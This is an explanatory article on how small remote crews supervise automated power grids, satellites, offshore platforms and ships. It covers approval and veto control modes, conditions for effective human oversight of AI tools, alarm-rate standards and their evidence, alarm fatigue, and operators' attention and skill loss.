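# Supervising AI-run grids, satellites and offshore plants with very small crews

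## What remote operators of automated infrastructure do

Power grids, satellites and some offshore platforms run automatically for most of the day. Machinery takes measurements, makes adjustments and disconnects parts that fail. A few people in a control room, sometimes hundreds of kilometres away, set the goals, watch the process and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. The operator is the person on shift, and the operating company is the firm that runs the equipment, although the grid industry calls its companies "transmission system operators". A skeleton crew is a shift with only the people it needs for normal running and few or none to spare for an emergency.

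Whether a very small crew is enough depends first on its members' daily work, which varies considerably between industries.

### An ordinary shift

Controllers at the Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the power system and wholesale market across five regions, work twelve-hour shifts. AEMO's *A day in the life of...a Power System Operations Controller* describes a shift that begins and ends with a handover. In the first, a colleague explains what is happening on the system and what to expect over the next twelve hours. The controller then balances supply, watches voltages, manages outages and responds to incidents, working with shift partners and a manager in the room and with power stations and network companies by phone. The controller also studies the next day's planned outages and marks which ones will probably go ahead. Other control rooms divide the same work among more desks.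 IBEW 1245's *Inside NV Energy's Control Room* (2026) describes a Nevada control room where some operators look after the high-voltage lines and others match generation to demand. Britain's control room divides its teams by time, according to NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?*, with forecasters working more than a day ahead and an energy team working from four hours ahead to real time.

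All this work rests on a repeated check of the grid. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes it step by step for North American control rooms. Software takes the present state of the grid and calculates whether losing any one line, transformer or generator would overload anything else, testing each in turn. A large region may have over 9,000 such cases. The rules require a reliability assessment every 30 minutes, and most companies do one every five. The operator does nothing until the next run unless the software finds a problem. In that case, the operator looks for the cause, tests a remedy and applies it. Operators try free measures first, such as switching a capacitor, then costly ones, such as changing which power stations run. They cut off customers only as a last resort. The grid is less automated than it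 looks on the control room's screens, because most control actions still pass through people talking to field crews and other control rooms.

Some days are much harder than others. On 20 June 2023, wind power in Texas fell nearly 1,800 megawatts short of the forecast on an afternoon of near-record demand, with sunset approaching. Billo's *A Day in the Life of a System Operator* follows the evening hour by hour from a planning director's office. The grid stayed in normal conditions, but the operators later told Billo how stressful such days are.

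A satellite controller has a more scripted job. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-5P, which measures the atmosphere, has two daily contacts for commands and checks. *Automation of the Sentinel-5P Routine Pass Activities* (Mesples, Moore and colleagues, 2023) lists the controller's steps in each: connect the link to the ground station, confirm the signal, monitor the spacecraft's health while it is in view, request the stored logs and data, delete old records and disconnect. Controllers, whom ESA calls "drivers", follow procedures that engineers have written, and anything unusual goes to an on-call engineer.

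Onshore control rooms for offshore platforms fall between the two. *Remote operation of Valemon* (Gjertsen, 2016) describes Statoil's plan to run a North Sea gas platform from Sandsli in Bergen. Two operators would be on duty day and night, and the platform would alternate between 14 days with people aboard and 28 days without. When nobody was aboard, the operators would make a field worker's rounds using more than 150 cameras. Ivar Aasen, another Norwegian platform, has permanent staff on board. According to Aker BP's *Ivar Aasen now operated from Trondheim*, its onshore operators also activate work permits and handle ships and helicopters that come within 500 metres. These duties mean that they spend much of their shift coordinating other people.

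### The layers beneath the operator

Operators are the slowest layer of control. On a grid, the fastest is protection. A relay measures the current in a line and opens a breaker without operator input. It acts within a fraction of a second when it detects a short circuit, and more slowly when the line is only overheating. It protects the equipment rather than the grid. Anderson and colleagues point out that when an overloaded line trips, its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload and trip too. A relay can therefore start a blackout even when it works perfectly, which is why operators spend so much effort on failures that have not happened yet.

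Automatic regulators come next. Automatic generation control adjusts power stations' output every few seconds to keep supply in step with demand, and voltage regulators do a similar job at each generator. Operators choose the targets that the regulators hold. Optimising software sits above these and works over minutes to a day. It calculates the cheapest safe pattern of generation and runs the what-if checks, and AI is now entering the control room at this level. In 2024 Anderson and colleagues knew of few, if any, machine-learning tools in use for those checks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first AI systems to reach a grid control room, a tool that suggests ways to relieve congested lines. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) calls human operators the backbone of today's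 grid and then assumes AI agents working at the same level as them.

Operators act after the automatic systems have responded. Kelly's *Control Room of the Future* (2024) divides their job into making sense of the data, deciding what to do, and acting, which includes checking that the action worked. These steps take minutes, and North American rules usually allow fifteen minutes for the most dangerous violations.

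Platforms and satellites have similar layers, but they also have the advantage of a safe state, a condition in which people can leave them without further harm. The Valemon platform is designed to shut down automatically if it loses contact with the control room. Most spacecraft, according to Mesples and colleagues, can protect themselves well enough that nobody on the ground has to respond at once. A grid has no safe state, because switching it off is the harm everyone is trying to prevent.

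### Approval, veto and closed loop

Software may be able to work out a remedy without having the authority to apply it. Anderson and colleagues use a training simulator in which three parallel lines join Seattle and Renton. Line 3 is out of service, and lines 1 and 2 each carry about 70 per cent of their limit. If either failed, the other would have to carry both loads, which is about 140 per cent of its limit by mental arithmetic and 134.8 per cent by the software's more exact calculation. The surviving line would then trip, and a cascade could follow, so somebody ought to reduce the flow before either line fails, for instance by turning one power station down and another up.

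In approval mode, the software works out a change, shows it to the operator and does nothing until the operator accepts. In veto mode, it announces the change and carries it out after, say, two minutes unless the operator stops it. In closed-loop control, it measures the power flows, picks the change and sends the orders to the power stations without human input, and the operator finds out from the display.

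If the operator is busy with another fault, approval mode leaves the lines exposed, whereas veto mode goes ahead when no one objects and closed-loop control acts without asking. The risk is different if a switch reading is wrong and line 3 is actually in service. Operators routinely check for such errors. When the display shows zero flow, which implies an open breaker, they ask whether the breaker really is open. Approval mode leaves time for that question, veto mode allows two minutes, and under closed-loop control the power stations have already changed their output by the time anyone asks. The main danger is therefore an overloaded crew in approval mode and mistaken software in the other two.

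Leyli-abadi and colleagues classify the possible arrangements by who may act. AI can advise a human who carries out every action, human and AI can both act, or AI can run whole functions that the human only combines. In their fullest form of automation, control must return to the human at the finest level of detail when a fault occurs. The operator who normally does the least would then have to do the most intricate manual work while dealing with a fault.

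### What a supervisor can predict

Operators can usefully approve or veto an action only if they can tell in advance whether it is a good one. Fixed-rule automation makes this fairly easy. The Sentinel-5P scripts send each command only if the previous step succeeded, and if a check fails, they stop and a person takes over. A controller who has read the procedure therefore knows what comes next. The team injected spacecraft failures into a simulator to confirm that the scripts stopped, and tests on the live system still turned up occasional surprises, but these were faults in scripts that people could read and correct.

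A learned system's behaviour comes from its training examples, so what a supervisor knows beforehand is mostly how often it was right on cases like those in its tests. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, name several obstacles to overseeing AI, including probabilistic outputs, opaque workings and performance that can drift over time. Drift is a worse problem on grids because the layout of the network changes constantly, which Anderson and colleagues blame for the difficulty of training such tools at all. Operators are also poorly placed to notice drift, because one shift contains only a handful of cases. Gaube and colleagues assign that job to "systemic oversight", in which specialists study records over days or weeks. A company that automates with learned software needs those specialists as well as the people on shift, which reduces any savings it hoped to make.

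Language models are even harder to predict because they interpret requests in ordinary language, choose which programs to call and combine the calls. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) finds new kinds of failure in power systems when these abilities are connected to grid functions. One way to constrain a model is to enforce rules from outside it. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) presents a control-room assistant that does this and shows the operator figures taken directly from the grid software, not written by the model. These safeguards worked with four different models but failed when the researchers removed the outer layer. An operator could rely on the safeguards in this system, but the model's choices within them remained hard to predict.

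### Why companies reduce crews

Cost is the reason companies give most readily. Gjertsen's slides list lower running costs first and report two shifts saved at Valemon. But moving a control room ashore does not always save many jobs. According to AOG Digital's *Offshore Platforms Controlled from Land*, four of the roughly 70 people working on Ivar Aasen were control room operators. Aker BP said the other offshore staffing would not change. The company hoped instead for higher revenue from having its reservoir experts close to the control room, and for later savings from new digital tools.

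The larger benefit of remote operation is that one control room can run more equipment. In *MultiKon*, a Statoil research presentation, Hepsø ties the business case to how many facilities one location can control safely. Equinor's *Norway’s first platform to be remotely-operated from land* (2017) records the opening of Valemon's control room that year, and the trade site gCaptain reports that it had 14 operators across seven shifts. By March 2026, when the Norwegian offshore safety regulator Havtil audited it, the same room was also controlling offshore wind power for two other fields (*Equinor Valemon control room technical safety, process safety and automation*, 2026). The European Space Agency likewise wanted to free its controllers for other spacecraft or for less repetitive work. These gains in staff time can be slow to arrive. Mesples and colleagues found that automation first raised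 the team's workload for a long time. When they wrote, after a pandemic and the loss of key staff, people were still running the routine passes by hand.

Safety is another reason to run platforms from shore, because operators there are not at risk of dying in a platform fire or a helicopter crash on the way. Crews still have to visit for maintenance, though, and Gjertsen mentions their discomfort at entering an installation that has stood empty.

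Kelly reports that experienced grid operators are leaving, that companies struggle to find and train replacements, and that the volume of data is growing while the number of people in the control room stays roughly constant. A grid company can therefore end up with a skeleton crew without cutting any posts, because the work has grown.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person overseeing an automated system can make it safer only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The group, drawn from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, reached these four conditions by argument rather than measurement, and leaves open how much of each a given job requires. The conditions are still very useful for asking what a smaller or more distant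 crew loses.

Causal power means being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives the operator none, and Sterz and colleagues call such things "pseudo-options". A veto window too short for anyone to use is another. Remote operators control every valve through a communications link, which is why Valemon has two routes for its signals and shuts down if contact fails. Some grid equipment has no remote control, so a field crew must drive out and turn a crank. If the company has also cut its field crews, there may be nobody to carry out the operator's decision.

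Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation, including which action would help. Experienced grid operators know individual machines by their sound, vibration, temperature and even the resistance of the crank handle, and a camera conveys little of this. Remote staff also depend on messages that may not arrive. Mesples and colleagues warn that silence from an automated check can mean that all is well or that the automation has failed, and suggest a regular "heartbeat" signal to tell the two apart. A small crew has fewer people to notice such things. Moving operators ashore can help here too, if it puts them near the experts.

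Self-control, in this sense, is the ability to choose an action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles, work so dull that a normal person's attention is bound to wander. People also tend to become complacent about automation that seldom fails, checking it less than its reliability warrants. Before Valemon's control room opened, Gjertsen wondered whether its operators would have enough to do and wrote "tedious?" on a slide. With only two people on shift, an exhausted operator also has little chance of relief.

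Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. An operator's duties can conflict with this, especially in a small crew, where the person who keeps production going may also be the one who ought to stop it. An operator who must justify every override in a report may let a doubtful action pass to avoid the paperwork. Boredom can also reduce motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's marking of student tests. They often went through every test one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Control-room operators would probably recognise the complaint, although marking tests is very different from running a grid at night.

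The conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. Taking away an operator's power to act may therefore also weaken the operator's grasp of the situation, or at least confidence in it. Gaube and colleagues regard taking away this power as the most serious failure of badly designed oversight, because it leaves a person responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it.

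## Alarms and what happens when there are too many

A control room receives far more measurements than anyone could read, so operators learn of most faults through alarms. An alarm signals a condition that needs a timely response. A small crew depends on alarms more than a large one because fewer people are watching the screens between alarms.

### From sensor to response

A high-level alarm warns the operator before a tank overflows. A sensor measures the level, and software compares each reading with a threshold that an engineer has chosen. The threshold has to be low enough to leave the operator time to act and high enough that ordinary ripples do not cross it. When the level rises above the threshold, a horn sounds, a symbol flashes and a new line appears in the alarm list. The operator acknowledges the alarm, which stops the noise and turns the flashing symbol steady, then finds out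 why the level is rising, cuts the inflow or opens a drain, and checks that the level falls. The symbol goes out once the level has dropped slightly below the threshold. Engineers leave this gap, called the deadband, because a level hovering at the threshold would otherwise set off the alarm repeatedly. They call an alarm that does this a chattering alarm.

An operator can acknowledge an alarm in a second, but responding to it may take many minutes. A log that shows every alarm as acknowledged is therefore poor evidence that anyone dealt with the faults.

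### The targets and their evidence

Companies judge their alarm systems mainly against three documents. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, which published the first edition in 1999. ISA-18.2 is an American standard and IEC 62682 an international one. Their targets are nearly the same. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets them out for large plants with a central control room:

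| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, steady running | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Alarms still active after about a day | under 5 (ISA, IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |
| Mix of priorities | about 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | – |

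By the usual definition, an alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and lasts until the rate falls below five per ten minutes. EEMUA regards 20 to 100 alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as hard to cope with, and expects that above 100 the operator will very likely give up on the alarm system.

These rates are per operator, so crew size matters. A company that gives one person two desks at night doubles that person's alarm rate without changing any thresholds. The fourth edition of the guide, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), has a section on unoccupied and remote control rooms that covers plant spread over a wide area and the links that carry its signals.

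These targets rest on less evidence than their wide use suggests. In the late 1990s the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, surveyed 96 operators at 15 sites and found an average of about five alarms per ten minutes. EEMUA's guide grew out of that work, but its target of less than one was an aspiration, far below the rate at the plants surveyed. The IChemE Safety Centre justifies the steady-running target by assuming that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover, yet the upset target allows only one minute per alarm.

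Research support for that one minute came five years after the target. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes how Reising and two colleagues studied videos of operators handling upsets in a training simulator and estimated that they spent about 49 seconds on each alarm, on average. Earlier researchers on mental workload had advised against keeping people busy for more than 80 per cent of the available time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives 61 seconds per alarm, or roughly ten alarms in ten minutes. The calculation is sensible, but it treats alarms as separate jobs, and in a real upset many of them have the same cause.

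### What plants achieve and what operators can handle

The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a group of process companies working with Honeywell, wanted to know whether anyone could meet the targets. Reising and Montgomery gathered 90 monthly records from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants. The average was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes and the median was 1.77. About a third of the consoles met EEMUA's target of less than one, and roughly a quarter fell between one and two.

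Peak alarm rates were much worse. Every console exceeded ten alarms in at least one ten-minute period. Two never exceeded 20, but the other 35 had periods with 31 to 50 alarms, and 24 of them passed 100 at least once. The study did not record which peaks followed upsets, so the two best consoles may simply have had none. The companies also admitted that their better consoles were over-represented. But the monthly averages included upsets, so the rates in steady running were probably somewhat lower than reported.

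None of this shows whether missing the targets does harm. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, commissioned Louisiana State University to test that directly. In the first experiment, described in Uhack's *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2010), 39 volunteers ran a simulated liquid pipeline at different alarm rates, with the alarms listed either by time or by priority. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, by two people involved in the programme, reports that response times did not differ between one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes but were significantly longer at 20. But the volunteers were students, each run covered only ten minutes, and a third of the alarms were high priority, a far higher share than in a real plant.

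The second experiment, Buddaraju's *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011), put 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators through one-hour runs at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes, with the 80-15-5 mix of priorities that the standards recommend. They spent about 19 seconds on each alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. The slowdown between 25 and 30 alarms was statistically significant. At 30 alarms, the operators had only 20 seconds for each, so a queue formed. They kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by letting the low-priority ones wait. Buddaraju tested the highest rate only with alarms grouped by priority, so a chronological list might have caused trouble at a lower rate.

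David Strobhar of the Center took this to mean that ten alarms in ten minutes is a very conservative limit. In Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator*, he suggests that 20 to 25 may be possible with better operators and displays. But the trade magazine Chemical Engineering says operators can manage even ten only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the experiment deliberately left out an operator's other work, such as taking phone calls and issuing permits. Its operators needed about half the 49 seconds that Reising's team had estimated from more realistic upsets. The upper limit of 25 to 30 alarms is therefore for someone who does nothing but answer them. The onshore operators who also handle ships and helicopters around a Norwegian platform have much less time, and ten seems about right for them.

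The professionals also did some of the students' test. At ten alarms per ten minutes, the two groups performed about equally, but at 20 alarms the professionals were about twice as fast. A manager who watches only quiet shifts therefore cannot tell which operators will cope with a shift that has many alarms.

### Ships with nobody in the engine room

Many ships now leave their engine rooms unattended for part of the day, and the engineers rest unless an alarm calls them. These ships resemble remote plants with skeleton crews, and their alarm data are unusually good. Lloyd's Register, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships and checks that ships meet them, summarises more than 40 million logged events from 11 ships over more than 2,000 days in *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025).

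*Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) gives results for five ships approved for unattended running. The hours from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. passed without an alarm on 6, 9 and 17 per cent of nights on three of the ships, and on 62 and 70 per cent on the other two. On average, alarms disturbed about 63 per cent of these rest periods. To be approved, a ship must run unattended for four to six hours during sea trials, but in service between 38 and 84 per cent of intervals of that length contained at least one alarm. The trial is evidently a poor guide to an ordinary night, and an owner who reduces the engine-room watch because of it is partly relying on engineers being woken to deal with alarms.

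The peak alarm rates were higher than any in the console study. The busiest ten minutes ranged from 21 alarms on a product tanker to 4,691 on a cruise ship, nearly eight a second, and no ship kept its peak to ten alarms or fewer. According to Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload*, fewer than half of the ships averaged 30 alarms an hour or fewer. Lloyd's Register had picked ships with good safety records, so the rest of the world's fleet may do worse, although the sample had no container ships or bulk carriers.

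### Overload

In an overload, alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them, even though they may all be correct. This happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm upset the plant in the morning, and the operators spent about five hours trying to steady it. A valve had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. The professionals in the pipeline experiment needed 19 seconds per alarm under far easier conditions.

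HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several factors. The control screens gave no overview of the process, maintenance was inadequate, and the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. The staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would not have fixed these problems, though they might have made it easier for the staff to see that the unit should be shut down.

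Ships' crews describe the same experience. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024) reports on interviews with 65 watchkeeping officers aboard 15 ships. Of the engine-room officers, 38 per cent said that a large fault "always" forces them to accept alarms without time to read them. One said you have to choose "between the alarm list and keeping the ship safe". In another account, two engineers had to stop what they were doing to acknowledge alarms one at a time, mainly to end the noise so they could think.

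### Learned disregard

An operator with plenty of time to read an alarm can also ignore it because the previous fifty needed no action. This is called alarm fatigue, and even a detector with excellent specifications can cause it.

Suppose software makes 10,000 checks a week and only 2 of them coincide with a real fault. The detector catches 95 per cent of real faults and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the healthy cases. In an average week it produces 1.9 true alarms (95 per cent of 2) and about 100 false ones (1 per cent of 9,998). Of some 102 alarms, fewer than 2 per cent are real. In general, if *p* is the share of checks with a real fault, *d* the share of faults the detector catches and *f* the share of healthy cases it flags by mistake, then

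share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When faults are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on the false-flag rate, *f*. A detector that caught every fault would raise that share only to 2 per cent, while cutting false flags from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 16 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only one false flag in about 5,300 healthy checks.

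A system can meet the alarm-rate targets and still have this problem. A total of 102 alarms a week is about one every 100 minutes, a tenth of what EEMUA allows in steady running. An operator who covers a quarter of the week would meet about 50 false alarms and one real one every fortnight. That operator could reasonably expect the next alarm to be false, but would be wrong whenever the alarm was real. This problem is different from complacency about automation that seldom fails.

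At sea, the watchkeepers estimated that only 29 per cent of their ten most typical alarms required action, close to the 26 per cent that operators in HSE's survey had estimated in the 1990s. During one cruise ship's departure, Lloyd's Register's observers watched an officer silence 34 of 42 alarms as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The ship's log recorded 106 alarms. Some of the others went unnoticed because several sounded at once, and some did not sound again because the officer had silenced them without acknowledging them. On another large cruise ship, engineers receiving 105 alarms an hour estimated the number at 22. The captain of a third, which carried more than 6,000 passengers, wrote that the bridge team had alarm fatigue and was too likely to miss something important. The captain added that putting tape over the speaker had been about the only way to reduce the noise in the past.

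Some experimental evidence conflicts with this. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton asked people to pick out target alarms from a stream in which 2, 6 or 10 per cent were targets. The proportion of targets didn't affect how well they did, but the speed of the stream did. People can apparently spot rare alarms well when that is their task. Working in a control room is harder, because each response takes effort and operators remember how many earlier responses were wasted. Stanton's result suggests that the problem on ships is more one of motivation than of perception.

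### Silence

Operators can't tell from silence alone whether a plant is healthy or its alarm system has failed. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working at about 2:14 p.m., and the operators' screens showed no sign of the failure. Over the next two hours, power lines in the area failed one after another, but no alarms sounded in the control room. Shortly after 4 p.m. the failures spread out of Ohio. The blackout hit an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the official *Interim Report* (2003), and some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

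The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that FirstEnergy had not recognised or understood the worsening state of its own system. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported that investigators believed the company could have prevented the wider outage by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. Grid operators disconnect an area only as a last resort, and they don't do it when the system appears to be fine.

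The standard measures are poor at catching a failed alarm system, because a system that raises no alarms meets every rate target in the table. The usual protection is a regular "heartbeat" signal, like the one Sentinel-5P's engineers suggested, with an alarm if it stops. But these alarms can themselves go off too often. On one of Lloyd's Register's cruise ships, the most frequent alarm was the heartbeat alarm of the ballast-water treatment system, which went off 56,058 times in six months.

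### Remedies and what they can hide

Most companies start with rationalisation. A team of engineers and operators asks what an operator should do about each alarm, removes those that need no response, and records the reason and priority for the rest. Reviewing a whole plant takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests existing plants may begin with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat most often for no good reason. On the 11 ships, the ten most frequent alarms made up 12 to 90 per cent of the total, and 39 per cent on average.

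Schliemann-Haug and colleagues worked to reduce the alarms on a cruise ship. In seven days aboard, one of them and the ship's engineers dealt with six of the ten most frequent alarms, which had produced about 21 per cent of the alarm load over the previous six months. The owner later fixed the other four, which had produced another 27 per cent. None of these fixes needed advanced software. Some low-temperature alarms came from two incorrectly mounted valves, which made their controllers work backwards. Deleting those alarms or moving their thresholds would have lowered the alarm count just as much but left the valves wrong. The main danger of rationalisation is that a team will leave faults unrepaired in this way, especially where managers judge it by the alarm count.

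Suppression leaves an alarm in place but stops it from reaching the operator under certain conditions. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, lists many types, including time delays and state-based suppression. Time delays filter out brief signals. State-based suppression holds back alarms that make no sense in the plant's present state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that someone has switched off on purpose. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm themselves, preferably with a time limit after which it returns.

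Delaying, suppressing or shelving alarms can hide real faults. A delay leaves the operator less time to respond, and state-based suppression can hide a valid alarm if the software misidentifies the equipment's state. An alarm shelved with no time limit may never come back. This happens by accident on many ships. If an officer silences an alarm but does not acknowledge it, the alarm stays quiet when the measurement crosses the threshold again.

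A simulator study by the Center for Operator Performance tested how much alarm suppression helps. *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?*, in Chemical Processing, describes how 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant handled four versions of a compressor failure. The alarm system produced either about 250 alarms or, with state-based suppression, about five. The operators either made about 120 control moves by hand or used an automatic sequence that left them about eight. In each version, they also had to find an open valve that the display showed as closed.

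Alarm suppression and the automatic sequence both made the work feel much easier, but only the automatic sequence clearly reduced flaring, the burning of excess gas. With five alarms instead of 250, the plant flared about as much as before. The researchers measured total flaring until the operator found the bad valve, so this suggests that a shorter alarm list did little to help anyone find it sooner. That is not very surprising, since no alarm could point to a valve that the control system registered as closed. The researchers still counted the result in favour of both techniques, and an operator with a lower workload may well have more attention for the next problem.

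Grouping keeps every alarm on the screen but changes the order. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* reports that, in the student experiment, performance at the highest rate was about 40 per cent better when the display grouped alarms by priority. Among the professionals the benefit was too small to be statistically significant, perhaps because they faced far fewer high-priority alarms. Datta (2014), in *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response*, later tested 31 people, who responded fastest and most accurately with a revised version of the grouped display. The drawback of grouping is that low-priority alarms move to the bottom during a flood. If an engineer has given an alarm the wrong priority, or a minor symptom is the first sign of something serious, the operator sees it late. Stanton reviewed the published evidence on alarm reduction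 and found that alarm-reduction schemes had generally helped less than people expected, apparently because they took information away from operators.

AI triage goes further by using a model to group related alarms and show the operator those it classifies as important. *Control Room of the Future: AI Meets Digital Twin* (Choi, 2026) describes one such project for power grids, the SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool (SEA-IT). (SCADA is the software through which a control room collects measurements and sends commands.) The US Department of Energy funds SEA-IT, whose model runs on site instead of in the cloud. Choi, an engineer at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, gives no results for the tool but describes two general obstacles to AI in control rooms. Confidentiality agreements keep developers from getting the data they would need for training, and extreme events, which cause the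 worst alarm floods, may be unlike anything in a model's training data.

The literature of 2025 and 2026 appears to contain no measurements of AI alarm triage in working control rooms. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) comes fairly close. It uses statistical models to predict from operators' behaviour whether they will respond correctly to alarms. A supervisor could use these predictions to see when somebody needs help, but the paper does not test whether a machine can safely sort the alarms.

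Suppose that, in the base-rate example, a triage model removes 90 per cent of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the true ones. The operator would then see about 12 alarms a week instead of 102, and 15 per cent of them would be real, up from 2 per cent. But the original detector already missed about five faults a year, and the triage model would remove the alarms for about five more. A month-long test would include only about eight true alarms, and a model with this error rate would wrongly remove none of them about two times in three.

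## Attention and skill when the automation seldom fails

An alarm can only go off for a condition that somebody chose to measure. When the automation makes a mistake that sets off no alarm, the operator has to notice it unaided and may then have to do the automation's work by hand. Reliable automation makes this harder because attention declines during a long watch, people check the system less, and skills and plant knowledge fade without use. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, an operator who has just started a shift is fresh but may not have run the process by hand for two years.

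### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can and leave people an arbitrary mix of jobs, including the ones nobody knew how to automate. An operator who takes over during a fault therefore needs more skill than someone who runs the plant by hand every day, but has had less practice.

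Bainbridge gives the example of moving a process from one level to another. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the output settles smoothly at the new value, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have lost this skill. During a fault, these swings do extra harm because the operator can't tell whether they come from the fault or from the corrections.

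Bainbridge called the supervision of automatic control an impossible task. Companies install automatic control because it decides faster than people and takes more into account, so an operator cannot check its decisions one by one and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Grid operators are in much the same position when software offers a remedy it has tested against thousands of possible failures.

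The argument rests on reasoning and scattered studies of process operators, but it has held up. *The ironies of automation*, a review of three fields some thirty years later, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) see part of the same pattern in today's nuclear control rooms, where periods of low engagement can give way to sudden mental demand. The two psychologists, who work for the US nuclear regulator, expect this to become more pronounced in advanced reactors.

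### Attention during a long watch

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth tested how long people can watch for a rare signal. Volunteers sat in front of a blank dial for two hours while a pointer moved round it in one-second steps. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps instead of one, and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28 per cent in each of the other three.

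Bainbridge concluded from such work that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This conclusion is stronger than the figures alone support, since Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end. But those jumps came every two and a half minutes on average, whereas an operator may wait months for the automation to make a serious mistake.

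Most control-room work is also more varied than Mackworth's task of watching a dial, and can include phoning power stations and planning outages. The decline in attention matters most for the parts of the job that resemble his task, such as an onshore operator's camera rounds of an empty platform or a night spent watching software that needs no intervention. Bainbridge's answer was to leave the detection of rare faults to automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Having operators write down readings every hour is a traditional way to keep them attentive, but they can copy numbers without taking them in.

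### Checking reliable automation less

Automation complacency can affect an operator who is awake and busy. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this in 1993 with volunteers on a simplified flight simulator. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, some of which it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. The first group caught about 33 per cent of the faults the system missed, and the second caught about 82 per cent. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

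The volunteers could evidently see the faults, but they gave their attention to the tasks that needed it. This is fairly sensible and usually works, but it puts a small crew at greater risk than a large one, because each member has more other work. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, make the same point in a proposal for submarine crews who must review an AI's reasoning. They also warn of the opposite danger, alarm fatigue.

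Even the more reliable automation in the 1993 experiment missed one fault in eight, far more than any control room would tolerate. Rarer failures would give operators still less reason to check. But the volunteers could not know when the system was likely to fail, whereas an experienced operator may know that a forecast is poor at sunset or that a certain sensor sticks in cold weather.

Automation can also hide signs of a fault. A controller that compensates for a leak by opening a valve further and further keeps the level steady until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor their own controls for unusual movements and to fail obviously, although people usually prefer machines that degrade gracefully.

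Checking everything doesn't solve the problem either. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well. In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave volunteers 20 minutes to review 82 answers that an AI had marked, or about 15 seconds each. The volunteers were happier with a more selective approach, such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. Faas and colleagues did not measure whether this caught more errors, but a busy operator could at least keep it up.

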